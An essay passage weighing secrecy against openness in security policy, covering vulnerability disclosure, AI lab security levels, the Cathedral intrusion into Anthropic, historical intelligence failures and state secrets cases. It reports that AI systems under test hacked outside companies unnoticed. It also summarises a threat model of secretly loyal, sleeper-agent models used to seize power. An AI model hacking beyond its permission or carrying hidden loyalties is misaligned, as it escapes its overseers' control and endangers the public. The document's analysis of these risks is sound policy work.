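- **Intelligence, policing and military operations:** how valuable the flaw is, and whether there is another way to get the same result.
- **Commerce:** what would happen to American companies if it came out that the government had known.
- **International relations:** what would happen to relations with other countries.

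If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the government aims to tell the maker within seven business days. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders that decision every year.

Critics object that the charter lets agreements with contractors and foreign partners restrict what the government may disclose, so an agency that buys a flaw from a private company may be bound to keep it secret. They also object that the NSA runs the secretariat while using such flaws itself, and that a president can change the process, which is executive policy. A 2017 bill to put it into law failed. Another complaint is that the government publishes very few figures. In early 2025 it revealed that it had disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which had been through the process in an earlier year, but it did not say how many it had kept secret.

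The best-known failure began before the charter. The NSA had reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years while keeping it secret from Microsoft. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many users had not installed it. In May, the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

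Most laboratory flaws don't need a process like this. If American officials discover that a lock at an American laboratory doesn't work, they can't use the discovery against China, so they should tell the laboratory. The choice is harder when Chinese and American laboratories use the same chips or software. An official planning sabotage could then want to keep a flaw secret even though it also exposes American models. Barnett and Scher see a similar tension in deterrence by sabotage, which requires laboratories secure enough to keep models away from terrorists and criminals, but open enough for rival states to see inside and interfere. A government that accepted this reasoning might decide not to repair some flaws, without telling the companies why.

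The VEP offers a good precedent by keeping its rules public and its decisions about particular flaws secret. This second-order publicity gives critics something definite to criticise. The VEP largely ends when the government tells the maker about a flaw, so a laboratory version would need an extra step in which someone checks that the laboratory has made the repair.

### Standards, grades and flaws

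People have published a good deal about laboratory security without causing an obvious disaster. How much a publication helps a rival depends on the kind of information it contains.

| What someone publishes | Example | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| A standard | "Two people must approve any copying of the weights" | What a well-defended laboratory does |
| A grade | "This laboratory meets level 3" | Which laboratory may be easiest to enter |
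| A flaw | "This door doesn't lock" | How to get in |

The best-known standard comes from RAND's 2024 report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises its five security levels by the attackers that each can probably stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** professionals making a moderate effort or attacking whoever is easiest.
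- **SL3:** cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- **SL4:** most standard operations by the leading cyber powers.
- **SL5:** most of those powers' top-priority operations.

RAND's levels gave companies and outsiders a common way to talk about security. Companies had begun publishing safety policies in 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* has since compared twelve of them and lists protecting model weights as a common element. The SL5 draft comes from a group founded in March 2025 that wants laboratories to be able to reach the top level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Anthropic's deputy security chief, OpenAI's security chief and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA all contributed to the draft, though it doesn't necessarily represent their views.

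A good standard should protect a laboratory even if thieves have read it, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires. But a standard that no laboratory can meet yet can reveal flaws. The SL5 draft acknowledges that current commercial AI chips lack some of the protection it calls for, that private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough, and that nobody can reliably detect malicious material in training data. A foreign spy could conclude that every laboratory has these weaknesses. The spy would probably have guessed this anyway, and chip makers are more likely to start years of work on the missing protection if they know what their customers need.

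Grades are more useful to customers and investors, but many of them assess a company's documents rather than its defences. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) noted that company safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 10% on whether its risk thresholds came with measurable requirements for containing a model. Neither result shows whether anyone could break in. *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimated actual security and put frontier companies at roughly SL3. If that is right, they can stop criminals but not a determined state, which is the rival the tipping-off argument is about.

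Customers would probably learn more than spies from a grade for each laboratory, because a capable intelligence service can investigate the laboratories itself and most customers can't. The grades could still lead spies to the weakest laboratory.

Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on AI risks, came closer to publishing flaws in April 2025. Arnold thinks it had unusual inside access, probably because of its government ties. By Arnold's account, it reported serious weaknesses at every level of model development, including the supply of hardware from China. Some of the examples Arnold repeats include the kind of attack that is possible and its rough cost, which is more detail than a lawmaker needs to conclude that laboratories are insecure. They don't include the name of the exposed laboratory, so they are still far less useful to an attacker than a working method.

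The House Intelligence Committee spoke in much more general terms at its open hearing on July 21, 2026. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reported that former officials told members that China would use many kinds of spying against AI companies, and that American counterintelligence had fallen behind. The opening statements in the committee's *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026) mention security gaps only in broad terms, and Defense One's account includes no specific flaw at any laboratory. Defense One also reported that the White House had told agencies to help protect American AI but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum technology. Disclosing that gap lets Congress address it while giving Chinese spies almost no useful information.

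Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, told the same committee at a later hearing that the government should give laboratories classified warnings and help with investigations, and that the laboratories should meet serious security standards in return. Under this arrangement, the government and the laboratory could keep the details of a flaw secret while the standards were public.

Companies sometimes report their own failures. In July 2026, Anthropic said that AI systems it was testing had hacked into three outside companies earlier in the year without anyone noticing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident just over a week before. In other cases, the press reports the failure first. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude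 Mythos* described how outsiders had gained access to a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected users.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral claimed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours, through flaws in business software made by other companies. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) covered the claim, drawing on a Washington Post report about a draft of Cathedral's findings. Cathedral said its agents had found paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages. Cathedral had notified Anthropic.

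Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a "limited set" of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic account records. It said they had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights, and that they had earlier tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed.

Anthropic runs a programme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, and it accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing the full extent of its activity. Cathedral's report presents the findings as a "wake-up call for every company in America". To judge the accusation, outsiders would need to compare those rules with a record of what Cathedral did and what it told Anthropic. If Anthropic is right, the complaint is serious, because a company can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about.

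Both sides also had an interest in how the intrusion was described. Cathedral sells cybersecurity for military use and benefits from a famous victim, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic benefits if the breach looks small. Cathedral's account omitted the failed direct attack, and Anthropic might never have disclosed the breach on its own.

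The story gave rivals a hint by suggesting that ordinary business software was an easier way in than Anthropic's own. A senior official in the Trump administration reportedly feared that Chinese hackers could exploit similar flaws. But spies have attacked companies through their suppliers for years, and Yildirim's account names neither the software nor the flaws. Other companies that use the same products need more detail than that. The software makers can warn them privately or release a fix, but only if Cathedral or Anthropic has told the makers about the flaws.

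Anthropic's statement that the weights were safe doesn't fully address the worry about espionage. Engineers discuss unpublished training methods in meetings and internal messages, both of which Cathedral said its agents could reach.

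## How secrecy leads to mistakes

To justify secrecy under premise 4, officials have to show that it prevents more harm than it causes. Some of the harm it causes comes from honest mistakes, because people who decide in private are more likely to get things wrong and often take longer to find out.

### Why errors survive in private

Fewer people check secret work. If each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of noticing a particular error, five reviewers have a 41% chance of catching it (1 − 0.9^5), and fifty have a 99.5% chance.

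Secrecy also stops people from combining related facts. Intelligence agencies divide classified information into compartments so that a spy who gets into one learns little about the rest. One analyst may know that a rival laboratory has bought 50,000 chips, while a colleague knows that half of them don't work, and neither is allowed to tell the other.

The officials who run a secret project usually decide who reviews it. They may choose people they respect in good faith, but they are likely to respect people who share their assumptions. Reviewers who hope to be invited back also have a reason to soften their criticism.

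Outsiders can't repeat secret tests or calculations, such as the US government's unpublished tests of frontier models. When experts disagree in private, outsiders often hear only the conclusion and may think it was unanimous. The majority also never has to answer the objections in public.

### When more reviewers don't help

The figure of 99.5% overstates the benefit of openness, because reviewers are seldom independent. Suppose they all read the same summary, and there is a 50% chance that its writer left out the fact that would expose the error. If the summary includes the fact, each reviewer has a 20% chance of noticing the error, so each reviewer's overall chance is still 10%. But fifty reviewers together would catch the error only half the time, and another thousand would make no difference unless they could see the original evidence.

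| Reviewers | Five catch it | Fifty catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 10% chance each | 41% | 99.5% |
| 10% chance each, but all reading the same summary | 34% | 50% |
| Independent but unskilled, 1% chance each | 5% | 39% |

Fifty unskilled reviewers do slightly worse than five skilled ones, and they probably raise more mistaken objections that somebody has to answer. Openness helps most when it reaches a few skilled people officials would not have thought to ask.

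These differences change B, the gain from correction in the earlier test for disclosure. If a decision has a 20% chance of containing an error that would do 100 units of harm, increasing the number of independent reviewers from five to fifty gives a gain of 0.2 × 0.585 × 100, or about 12. If the reviewers all depend on the same summary, the gain is about 3.

Officials can now use AI models to check secret work, which adds reviewers without adding people who might leak. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so fifty copies are closer to one reviewer than to fifty. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, warn that ministries and allies using the same suppliers and model families could fail together. Outsiders would struggle to notice, since governments and suppliers have little reason to reveal how they use AI in diplomacy and intelligence.

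### Kantrowitz's case for openness

In *The Weapon of Openness*, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz (1989) argued that secrecy leads a country to make such damaging mistakes that, over a long peacetime rivalry, openness makes it stronger, even against a secretive enemy. He used "openness" to mean public access to the information needed for public decisions. He accepted that rivals would read this information too, but thought a democracy would gain more from it than they would.

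Kantrowitz drew on the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that science advances by trying things out and eliminating errors. Someone with a really new idea usually has to win support outside the hierarchy first, which is difficult if the project is secret. Kantrowitz distinguished "ordinary" errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" ones, which powerful people protect for the sake of money, politics or prestige. Opponents in open science fight over cherished errors at meetings and in journals, but in a secret project the side with more political strength tends to win. He expected secrecy to do the most damage in ambitious projects, where nobody can plan every step in advance.

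Kantrowitz's best example is cryptography. Bobby Ray Inman, a former director of the NSA, had objected to open research on codes because a handful of mathematicians might show other countries that their own codes were weak. Kantrowitz replied that if so, those countries' experts working in secret must be missing things that a small open group could find, and the NSA's experts might be missing things too.

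He made exceptions for wartime surprise and submarine positions. He would also have hidden the design of a decoy warhead while publishing the basic research on how to tell decoys from real ones. And he thought a new organisation could work well in secret during an emergency, because its staff would arrive with good habits and take time to lose them.

The history is less favourable to openness than Kantrowitz suggests. He points out that technology developed fastest in western Europe and America, where there was most openness, but those places had many other advantages. The Soviet Union was far more secretive than the United States and still launched the first intercontinental missile and the first satellite. Companies also develop most of their products in private. The leading American AI laboratories hide their training methods and remain ahead of Chinese developers who release their weights,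 although the American laboratories also have more chips and built on years of published research.

Secrecy has a mixed record even in cryptography. The NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis, an important way of attacking ciphers, more than a decade before academics published it. But mathematicians at its British counterpart, GCHQ, secretly invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, and GCHQ made little use of it. It became important only after outsiders invented it again.

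Kantrowitz gives no figures for how quickly a secret organisation decays. If every success counts as an emergency and every failure as decay, no evidence could prove him wrong. He also assumes that a rival needs a healthy research culture to benefit from what it reads, which is reasonable for a scientific paper but not for stolen model weights. His account of cherished errors is much more convincing, and it doesn't depend on open societies always winning.

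### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many Americans feared that the Soviet Union would soon have enough long-range missiles to destroy most American bombers in a surprise attack. In November 1957, US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. By mid-1961 it had four launchers. The agencies had lowered their forecasts for mid-1961 as the date approached, but the forecasts were still too high.

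| Date of estimate | Main estimate for mid-1961 | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | About 140 | 185 |
| August 1960 | CIA between the other two | About 50 | About 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "A few" | At least 120 |

The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* contains the February figures, and *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection edited by Bird and Bird, contains the others. In September 1961, the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force still thought there had been about 50 in mid-1961, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*.

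The agencies had already used the figure of 500 in 1956, to forecast Soviet long-range bombers. CIA economists then studied photographs of the planes and found tail numbers with endings such as 10 to 14 and 20 to 24, but never 15 to 19. They concluded that the factory built bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. The agencies eventually gave up the bomber forecast. But according to the journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, Air Force intelligence in effect changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number, which people outside the agencies had no way of knowing.

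Soviet secrecy did more than American secrecy to cause the mistake. The CIA had hardly any spies in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about missiles he didn't have. Air Force generals also wanted high estimates of the Soviet force because they would justify a large American one.

American secrecy helped prolong the overestimate of Soviet missile numbers. After 1958, the CIA stopped sending its national estimates to contractors, including RAND, whose analysts then relied on the Air Force's higher figures. They tested their conclusions against what they thought were cautious assumptions of 150 or 250 Soviet missiles, unaware that some agencies expected only 50. Senators who accused President Eisenhower of complacency didn't know that American U-2 spy planes were photographing Soviet territory, although the Soviets knew and had complained about it.

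The agencies also kept information from each other. The Air Force had a long list of suspected launch sites, but the chairman of the joint missile committee, an Air Force colonel, had to ask his own service for a written copy of its evidence. When analysts compared about 95 possible locations, they could confirm only the Soviet test range. According to a Department of Defense history, a group working on the question had reported this by April 1960, contradicting a two-month-old estimate.

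A more open debate would probably not have produced the right number of Soviet missiles. The press was already discussing the missile gap, but with little evidence. Time's *The Coming Missile Gap* cited a "Washington guesstimate" that the Soviets currently had ten. Day recounts in *Of myths and missiles* that Air Force analysts could always say more missiles were hidden in places the U-2 had not photographed. It took a secret satellite programme, Corona, to search enough of the country. Its first successful flight with a camera, in August 1960, brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The Soviet colonel Oleg Penkovsky, who was spying for the CIA and the British, also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

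So secrecy helped correct the error as well as prolong it. The government could still have published the Army and Navy forecasts without revealing the satellites. Khrushchev would have learned that some Americans doubted his boasts, but he may have known that already. In the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian John Prados said that William Whalen, an American officer who spied for the Soviets, had access to the secret estimates.

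### The October 2002 Iraq estimate

In September 2002, as the Bush administration argued for action against Iraq, senators asked the intelligence agencies for a formal estimate of Iraq's weapons. The agencies had never written a national estimate devoted to the subject, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a section of the later Senate report, and they finished this one in a few weeks. Congressional committees received the classified text on the evening of October 1. Three days later, the CIA published a "white paper" for members of Congress to use in the debate on war, according to Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Bush Speech Overstated Iraq Report; al-Qaida Link Wasn't Definite*.

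The Senate Intelligence Committee later compared the two versions. Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* gives the main differences.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper | What investigators found after the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical stocks | Probably 100 tonnes, possibly 500, with "little specific information" | Probably a few hundred tonnes, without the admission | No substantial stocks |
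| Chemical production | "We assess" that it has restarted | It has restarted | No credible sign of it after 1991 |
| Biological weapons | Iraq has some agents and could deliver them in several ways | The same, "potentially against the U.S. homeland" | No stocks or mobile factories |
| Drones | Probably meant for biological weapons; Air Force intelligence disagrees | No mention of the disagreement | The main assessment was wrong |

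Both versions also warned that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. Investigators found that Iraq had not tried to restart its nuclear programme after 1991.

Officials told the committee that they had removed phrases like "we judge" only for style, because the white paper was meant to give the whole government's view. They could not say who had added the words about the American homeland. The National Security Archive noted that even after the committee reported in 2004, large parts of its discussion of the white paper and related matters stayed blacked out while the CIA reviewed them.

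The classified estimate was wrong too, mainly for reasons other than American secrecy. In its *Case Study* of the failure, a presidential commission blamed thin evidence and poor analysis. Analysts knew that Iraq had hidden weapons before, and came to treat the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was still hiding them. Only a handful of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew of some of the decisions to destroy stocks and stop weapons work. Other countries' intelligence services made the same mistake.

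Nearly everything the agencies believed about mobile biological factories came from one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. The commission found that frequent reports on a subject looked like confirmation even when they all had the same source. Suppose the odds that a secret factory exists start at even, and each independent report doubles them. Five independent reports would raise the probability to 97%, but if all five repeat one informant, the probability should rise to only 67%.

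Poor communication inside the government made this worse. Serious doubts about Curveball emerged before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations in February 2003. Nobody told Powell about them, even though he was trying to remove doubtful claims from his speech.

Outside reviewers assessed one piece of evidence better than American officials had. The officials had held documents about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger since October 2002. They gave copies to the International Atomic Energy Agency the following February, and within weeks its inspectors established that the documents were forgeries. The inspectors found this before the war began, but it didn't prevent the decision to go to war.

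Secrecy is much more clearly to blame for the public's mistakes. Readers of the white paper couldn't see which doubts had been left out because the original was classified. Admitting to "little specific information" might have tipped Saddam off that the United States had few spies in Iraq. But the State and Energy Departments also doubted that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium, and thought they were for ordinary rockets. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that administration officials played down these objections. Stating them in full would have revealed very little to Iraq, which knew what the tubes were for.

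### The hydrogen bomb decision

It is harder to say whether the decision to build the hydrogen bomb was a mistake. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, a small group of American officials and scientists debated in secret whether to respond with a bomb perhaps a thousand times as powerful. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, met in October. All eight present advised against an all-out effort, and most of the commissioners agreed. President Truman then asked for a recommendation from a committee made up of the secretaries of state and defence and the commission's chairman. He met them for about seven minutes on January 31, 1950, and approved the work.

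The public had heard of the idea because a senator had mentioned a superbomb on television in November. But few people could judge the plan, and the design its supporters favored would not have worked. Within months, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and colleagues calculated that it needed far more tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, than its supporters had assumed. Ulam and the physicist Edward Teller found a workable design in 1951. With more reviewers, someone might have noticed the problem sooner, though the calculations were extremely difficult at the time.

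Secrecy had more effect on who took part in the decision. Two of the advisers, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in renouncing the hydrogen bomb. The public couldn't consider this proposal before Truman decided. An open debate might well have ended the same way, since many Americans were frightened and the Soviet Union was already working on its own. Klaus Fuchs had also given the Soviets information about the early American work, so the secrecy protected less than officials had hoped.

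### Candour and internal critics

Defenders of closed meetings say that people give more honest advice when they don't expect to read it in a newspaper. Oppenheimer's committee, for example, would have needed unusual courage to oppose the hydrogen bomb in public a few weeks after the news of the Soviet test. But a closed meeting doesn't protect advisers from their own government. In 1954 Oppenheimer lost his security clearance after officials brought charges that included his opposition to the bomb.

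The US Federal Reserve provides better evidence. In 1993, members of its interest-rate committee learned that transcripts of their meetings would become public after five years. The economists Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members then voiced less disagreement. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat also found more conformity, but newer members came better prepared, which seemed to outweigh the conformity. Intelligence officers may react differently from central bankers, but the prospect of publication probably makes people less candid even when it is years away.

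Privacy doesn't guarantee candour, however. At the JFK Library event, Kaplan said CIA analysts who had found few signs of Soviet missiles were too afraid to suggest there might be only a dozen, because nearly everyone assumed the Soviet Union wanted to be able to strike first. Analysts told the Iraq commission that politicians had not pressed them to change their judgments. Yet RAND found that the draft estimate lost caveats as it went up the chain of command, according to Business Insider.

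The claim that internal critics can find errors has stronger support. CIA economists disproved the bomber forecast, the Army and Navy made the closest missile estimates, and specialists at the Air Force and the Energy Department were right about Iraq. These critics had their own expertise and didn't work for the people they were criticising. To get the same benefit, an AI agency should give its critics separate budgets and access to the original evidence.

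Internal critics had much more trouble persuading anyone. Kaplan writes that few people took the Army and Navy's low missile figures seriously, partly because both services were competing with the Air Force for money. The Navy's intelligence chief had also refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. In 2002, members of Congress could read the dissents on Iraq in the classified estimate, but reportedly only a few senators read beyond the summary.

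A government can disclose that its experts disagreed without releasing the details of their discussions. For example, the Iraq white paper could have stated that the Air Force's drone specialists disagreed with the other agencies, without revealing which analyst said what.

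## How secrecy shelters abuse and entrenches power

The officials behind the missile gap and the Iraq estimate mostly believed what they wrote. Secrecy also protects officials who know they are doing wrong, and premise 4 has to include that harm too. Abuse means using power for improper ends, and others can usually stop it once they find out. Entrenchment is worse because it takes away their means of stopping abuse.

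### What officials can hide

An official with the power to keep secrets can hide an illegal wiretap, or steer a contract to a friend's company without competitors seeing the terms. Officials can also exaggerate a threat to win a bigger budget, or leak only the evidence that suits them. On September 8, 2002, the New York Times reported, citing unnamed officials, that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. Vice President Dick Cheney mentioned the story on television the same morning. The Energy Department specialists who disagreed couldn't lawfully publish their classified analysis.

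Secrecy can cause abuse as well as hide it. Suppose an official would gain 10 by steering a contract to a friend and lose 50 if anyone found out. If the chance of discovery is p, the expected result is 10 − 50p, so cheating pays when p is below 20%. With a public contract and a p of 40%, the official expects to lose 10. With a secret contract and a p of 5%, the official expects to gain 7.5. An auditor with a security clearance who raised p to 25% would make cheating unprofitable again without telling the public anything. (These numbers are illustrative.)

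### The accident report in *United States v. Reynolds*

On October 6, 1948, an engine on a B-29 bomber caught fire over Waycross, Georgia, and the plane broke up. Nine people died, including three civilian engineers who were helping the Air Force test secret electronic equipment. The engineers' widows sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

The Air Force first refused to release the report because its regulations kept such reports private. When a judge, William Kirkpatrick, ruled against it, the secretary of the Air Force added that the plane had been on a secret mission. The Air Force's chief lawyer swore that it could not release the report "without seriously hampering national security". Kirkpatrick asked to read the report to check whether it contained secrets. The government refused, so he treated negligence as proved and awarded the widows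 $225,000. An appeals court agreed with him.

In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award by six votes to three. The majority held that the government may withhold evidence when disclosing it poses a "reasonable danger" of exposing military secrets. If the circumstances convince a judge of that danger, the judge should not insist on reading the document, even alone. The plane had been testing secret equipment, so the majority thought the report might well mention it. They added that the widows could have questioned the three surviving crew members, whom the Air Force had offered as witnesses.

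The majority wrote that judges must not surrender control over evidence "to the caprice of executive officers". Fisher objects in *Examining the State Secrets Privilege* that the majority did just that when it ruled for the government without looking at the report. The widows settled for $170,000.

In February 2000, Judith Palya Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, found a website that sold declassified accident reports and bought this one for $63. The Los Angeles Times' *A Daughter Discovers What Really Happened* recounts her disappointment that it contained nothing about her father's secret research. She learned instead that the pilot had shut down the wrong engine, and that maintenance staff had not followed orders to install heat shields against engine fires.

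*The Irony of a Faustian Bargain* (Rudenstine, 2013) adds that the Air Force's second investigation had found the plane unfit to fly, and that the Air Force gave two false answers to the widows' written questions. The Air Force also misled a senior executive at RCA about the causes of the crash. RCA employed some of the engineers and needed the truth to decide whether to let its staff fly on such planes. A civilian engineer who survived wrote decades later that he had not known where the escape hatch was.

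The report did contain some details that a spy might have wanted, including the squadron's name, a description of the mission as an "electronics project" and the need for a plane that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or higher. When the families sued again, Aldisert (2005) ruled for a federal appeals court in *Herring v. United States* that the Air Force had not defrauded the courts, since its claim of secrecy could reasonably cover the workings of the B-29. But the families had to meet a very demanding standard, which included proving perjury, and their failure to meet it doesn't show that publishing the report would have helped the Soviet Union.

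Premise 1 looks weak here. Newspapers reported within days of the crash that the plane had been testing secret electronic equipment. The Soviet Union had already copied the B-29 from American planes that landed on its territory during the war. Even the Department of Justice's *Herring v. United States*, a brief defending the Air Force, conceded that there was no known sign that the B-29's history of engine fires had been classified. Details of planned repairs might still have been new to the Soviets, but the Air Force could have blacked those out, so premise 5 fails. Showing Kirkpatrick the whole report would have carried almost no risk.

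Rudenstine thinks that the Air Force wanted to avoid embarrassment and that government lawyers wanted a precedent. The Department of Justice denies that officials lied to obtain a new privilege for military secrets, and points out that only a few pages of the original brief dealt with such secrets. The brief mainly argued that the executive branch could withhold any document in the public interest. This is a fair answer to the charge of lying, but it suggests that keeping this information from the Soviets was not the lawyers' main concern. The Air Force also had a reason for secrecy unrelated to rivals, since witnesses speak more freely to crash investigators in private.

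The settlement cost the widows $55,000, but the precedent affected many more people. The Los Angeles Times counted five formal claims of the privilege from 1953 to 1970 and 50 from 1970 to 1994. The government has used it against an engineer who accused a defence contractor of submitting false test results, and to protect an FBI file on a schoolboy who got a lot of foreign mail because he was writing an encyclopedia. Some of the cases may have involved important secrets. But Erwin Griswold, who had argued in court for suppressing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, later wrote that officials who classify documents worry mainly about "governmental embarrassment" (quoted in The New York Review of Books).

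### The Church Committee

The widows knew there was a report to ask for, but the public had known nothing for years about the programmes that a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church investigated in 1975 and 1976.

The Church Committee found that the FBI ran a programme called COINTELPRO from 1956 to 1971 to disrupt domestic political groups. The FBI also bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and sent him an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself. The CIA opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973, and the NSA obtained copies of millions of private telegrams. Presidents of both parties used the agencies for political purposes.

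Officials could give a tipping-off argument for some of this. Soviet agents would have stopped using the post if they had known the CIA was opening letters to and from the Soviet Union. But the argument doesn't cover the letter to King, because Moscow could have done little with it except embarrass the United States.

COINTELPRO ran for 15 years without any court or congressional committee stopping it. The FBI ended it in April 1971, weeks after burglars stole files from one of the bureau's Pennsylvania offices and sent copies to newspapers. After the Church Committee reported, Congress set up permanent intelligence committees and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court.

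### Why secrecy protects itself

Congress could make those reforms because it eventually saw the evidence. Critics of a secret programme usually have to challenge it without evidence, which is why secrecy tends to last. Under *Reynolds*, for example, a judge should look harder at a claim of secrecy if the other side shows a strong need for the document, but that need is difficult to show without having read it.

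Amnesty International and others ran into the same problem when they challenged an American surveillance law. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed their case because they couldn't show that the government was likely to have intercepted their communications. That June, the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about several surveillance programmes, including a court order for the phone records of Verizon's customers. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could use the order to show that the government had collected its records and get its own case heard. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the phone-records programme.

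Legislators who know a secret may be unable to act on it. Senator Ron Wyden knew about the phone-records programme because he sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. In 2011 he warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government interpreted the law, but he couldn't lawfully tell them what the interpretation was, so voters could hardly demand a change.

### The double black box

The law professor Ashley Deeks expects AI to make secret decisions even harder to check. In a Just Security essay, Deeks calls security agencies' use of AI a "double black box". The agencies are one black box because outsiders can't see how they decide, and many AI systems are another because even their users can't tell why they gave a particular answer.

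Suppose an agency wrongly puts someone on a list of suspected foreign agents. An inspector with a security clearance can ask the analyst why, and may discover that the reasons were illegal or foolish. But if the analyst relied on a model that gave the person a score of 0.93, the analyst may have no reasons to offer. The inspector then has to work out whether the model is accurate, whether using it was lawful, and who is to blame. Deeks argues that secrecy encourages carelessness and groupthink even among well-meaning officials, and that opaque software gives them another way to miss their errors.

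AI could also make an agency easier to inspect, because AI systems can leave records that human officials don't. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, notes in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* that many AI systems write out their reasoning and create records automatically, which other AI systems could search for suspicious behaviour. But the written reasoning may not show how the system actually reached its answer, and the records help only if the agency keeps them and lets an overseer read them. According to Forethought, government contracts often forbid AI companies to retain any data, so those companies can't check the records themselves.

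### How a few people could use AI to seize power

People who want to seize power have always needed many others to help them. In December 2024, the president of South Korea declared martial law, and parliament voted it down within hours. Several military commanders had refused to carry out orders, and Forethought thinks their refusal probably prevented something much worse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

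A leader could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only the leader. A president might do this openly, announcing that government AI systems will put presidential orders first and winning the argument during a crisis. Military robots might also have instructions to obey both the law and the head of state, with no rule for what to do when the two conflict.

Secrecy matters more when someone builds a hidden loyalty into a model. Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI company is most likely to do this. Once AI systems do most of the company's research, the head could tell them to make the next model secretly loyal, and no employee would need to know. That model could pass the loyalty on to the successor it helped build. After several generations of models, the armed forces might buy a system that passes every test and later takes part in a coup.

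A few people could also keep the strongest models to themselves. By 2030, the largest AI company may have enough computing power for about 10^23 calculations per second, while estimates for a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain, the company could run between one million and ten billion copies of a human-level system. The head of the company could demand unmonitored use of these systems to save time, and a president could demand it for national security. Either could then use the copies to plan strategy, design weapons or break into military networks.

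Even a short period of exclusive access could matter if progress speeds up. Davidson puts a 40% chance on AI advancing as much in the first four months after it takes over AI research as it would in three years at recent rates. At that speed, a 30-day head start would equal about nine months of progress at recent rates.

All this requires AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025, when Davidson and colleagues published the report. They thought it would have been very difficult at that time to give a well-known model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. Researchers had trained "sleeper agents", models that behave badly only when a certain trigger appears, but a model that intelligently pursued one person's interests in every situation would be much harder to build. The report does not estimate the overall probability of a coup.

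Forethought argues that takeovers usually need secrecy because too many people would resist if they knew. This is plausible for a sudden coup, but leaders in Hungary and Venezuela weakened the checks on their power largely in public. Openness gives opponents a chance to organise, but they may still lose.

### Transparency and information security

Davidson and colleagues recommend both more transparency and strict information security, which look like opposites. For the most part they apply to different things.

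| Information | What Davidson and colleagues recommend | How much it would help a rival |
|---|---|---|
| What models can do, including unreleased ones | Publish it, or tell several trusted groups | A little |
| Who uses AI for military work or AI research, and how | Tell trusted outsiders and publish a redacted version | Some |
| The written rules for a model's behaviour | Show users; for military work and AI research, publish a redacted version | A little |
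| Model weights, and versions without safeguards | Restrict access, record use and require several people's approval | A great deal |
| Training data, code and the model's internal workings | Give auditors thorough access | A great deal |

The ratings in the last column are rough judgements. A company can follow the first four rows together, because it can tell people what a model does without letting them copy or alter it.

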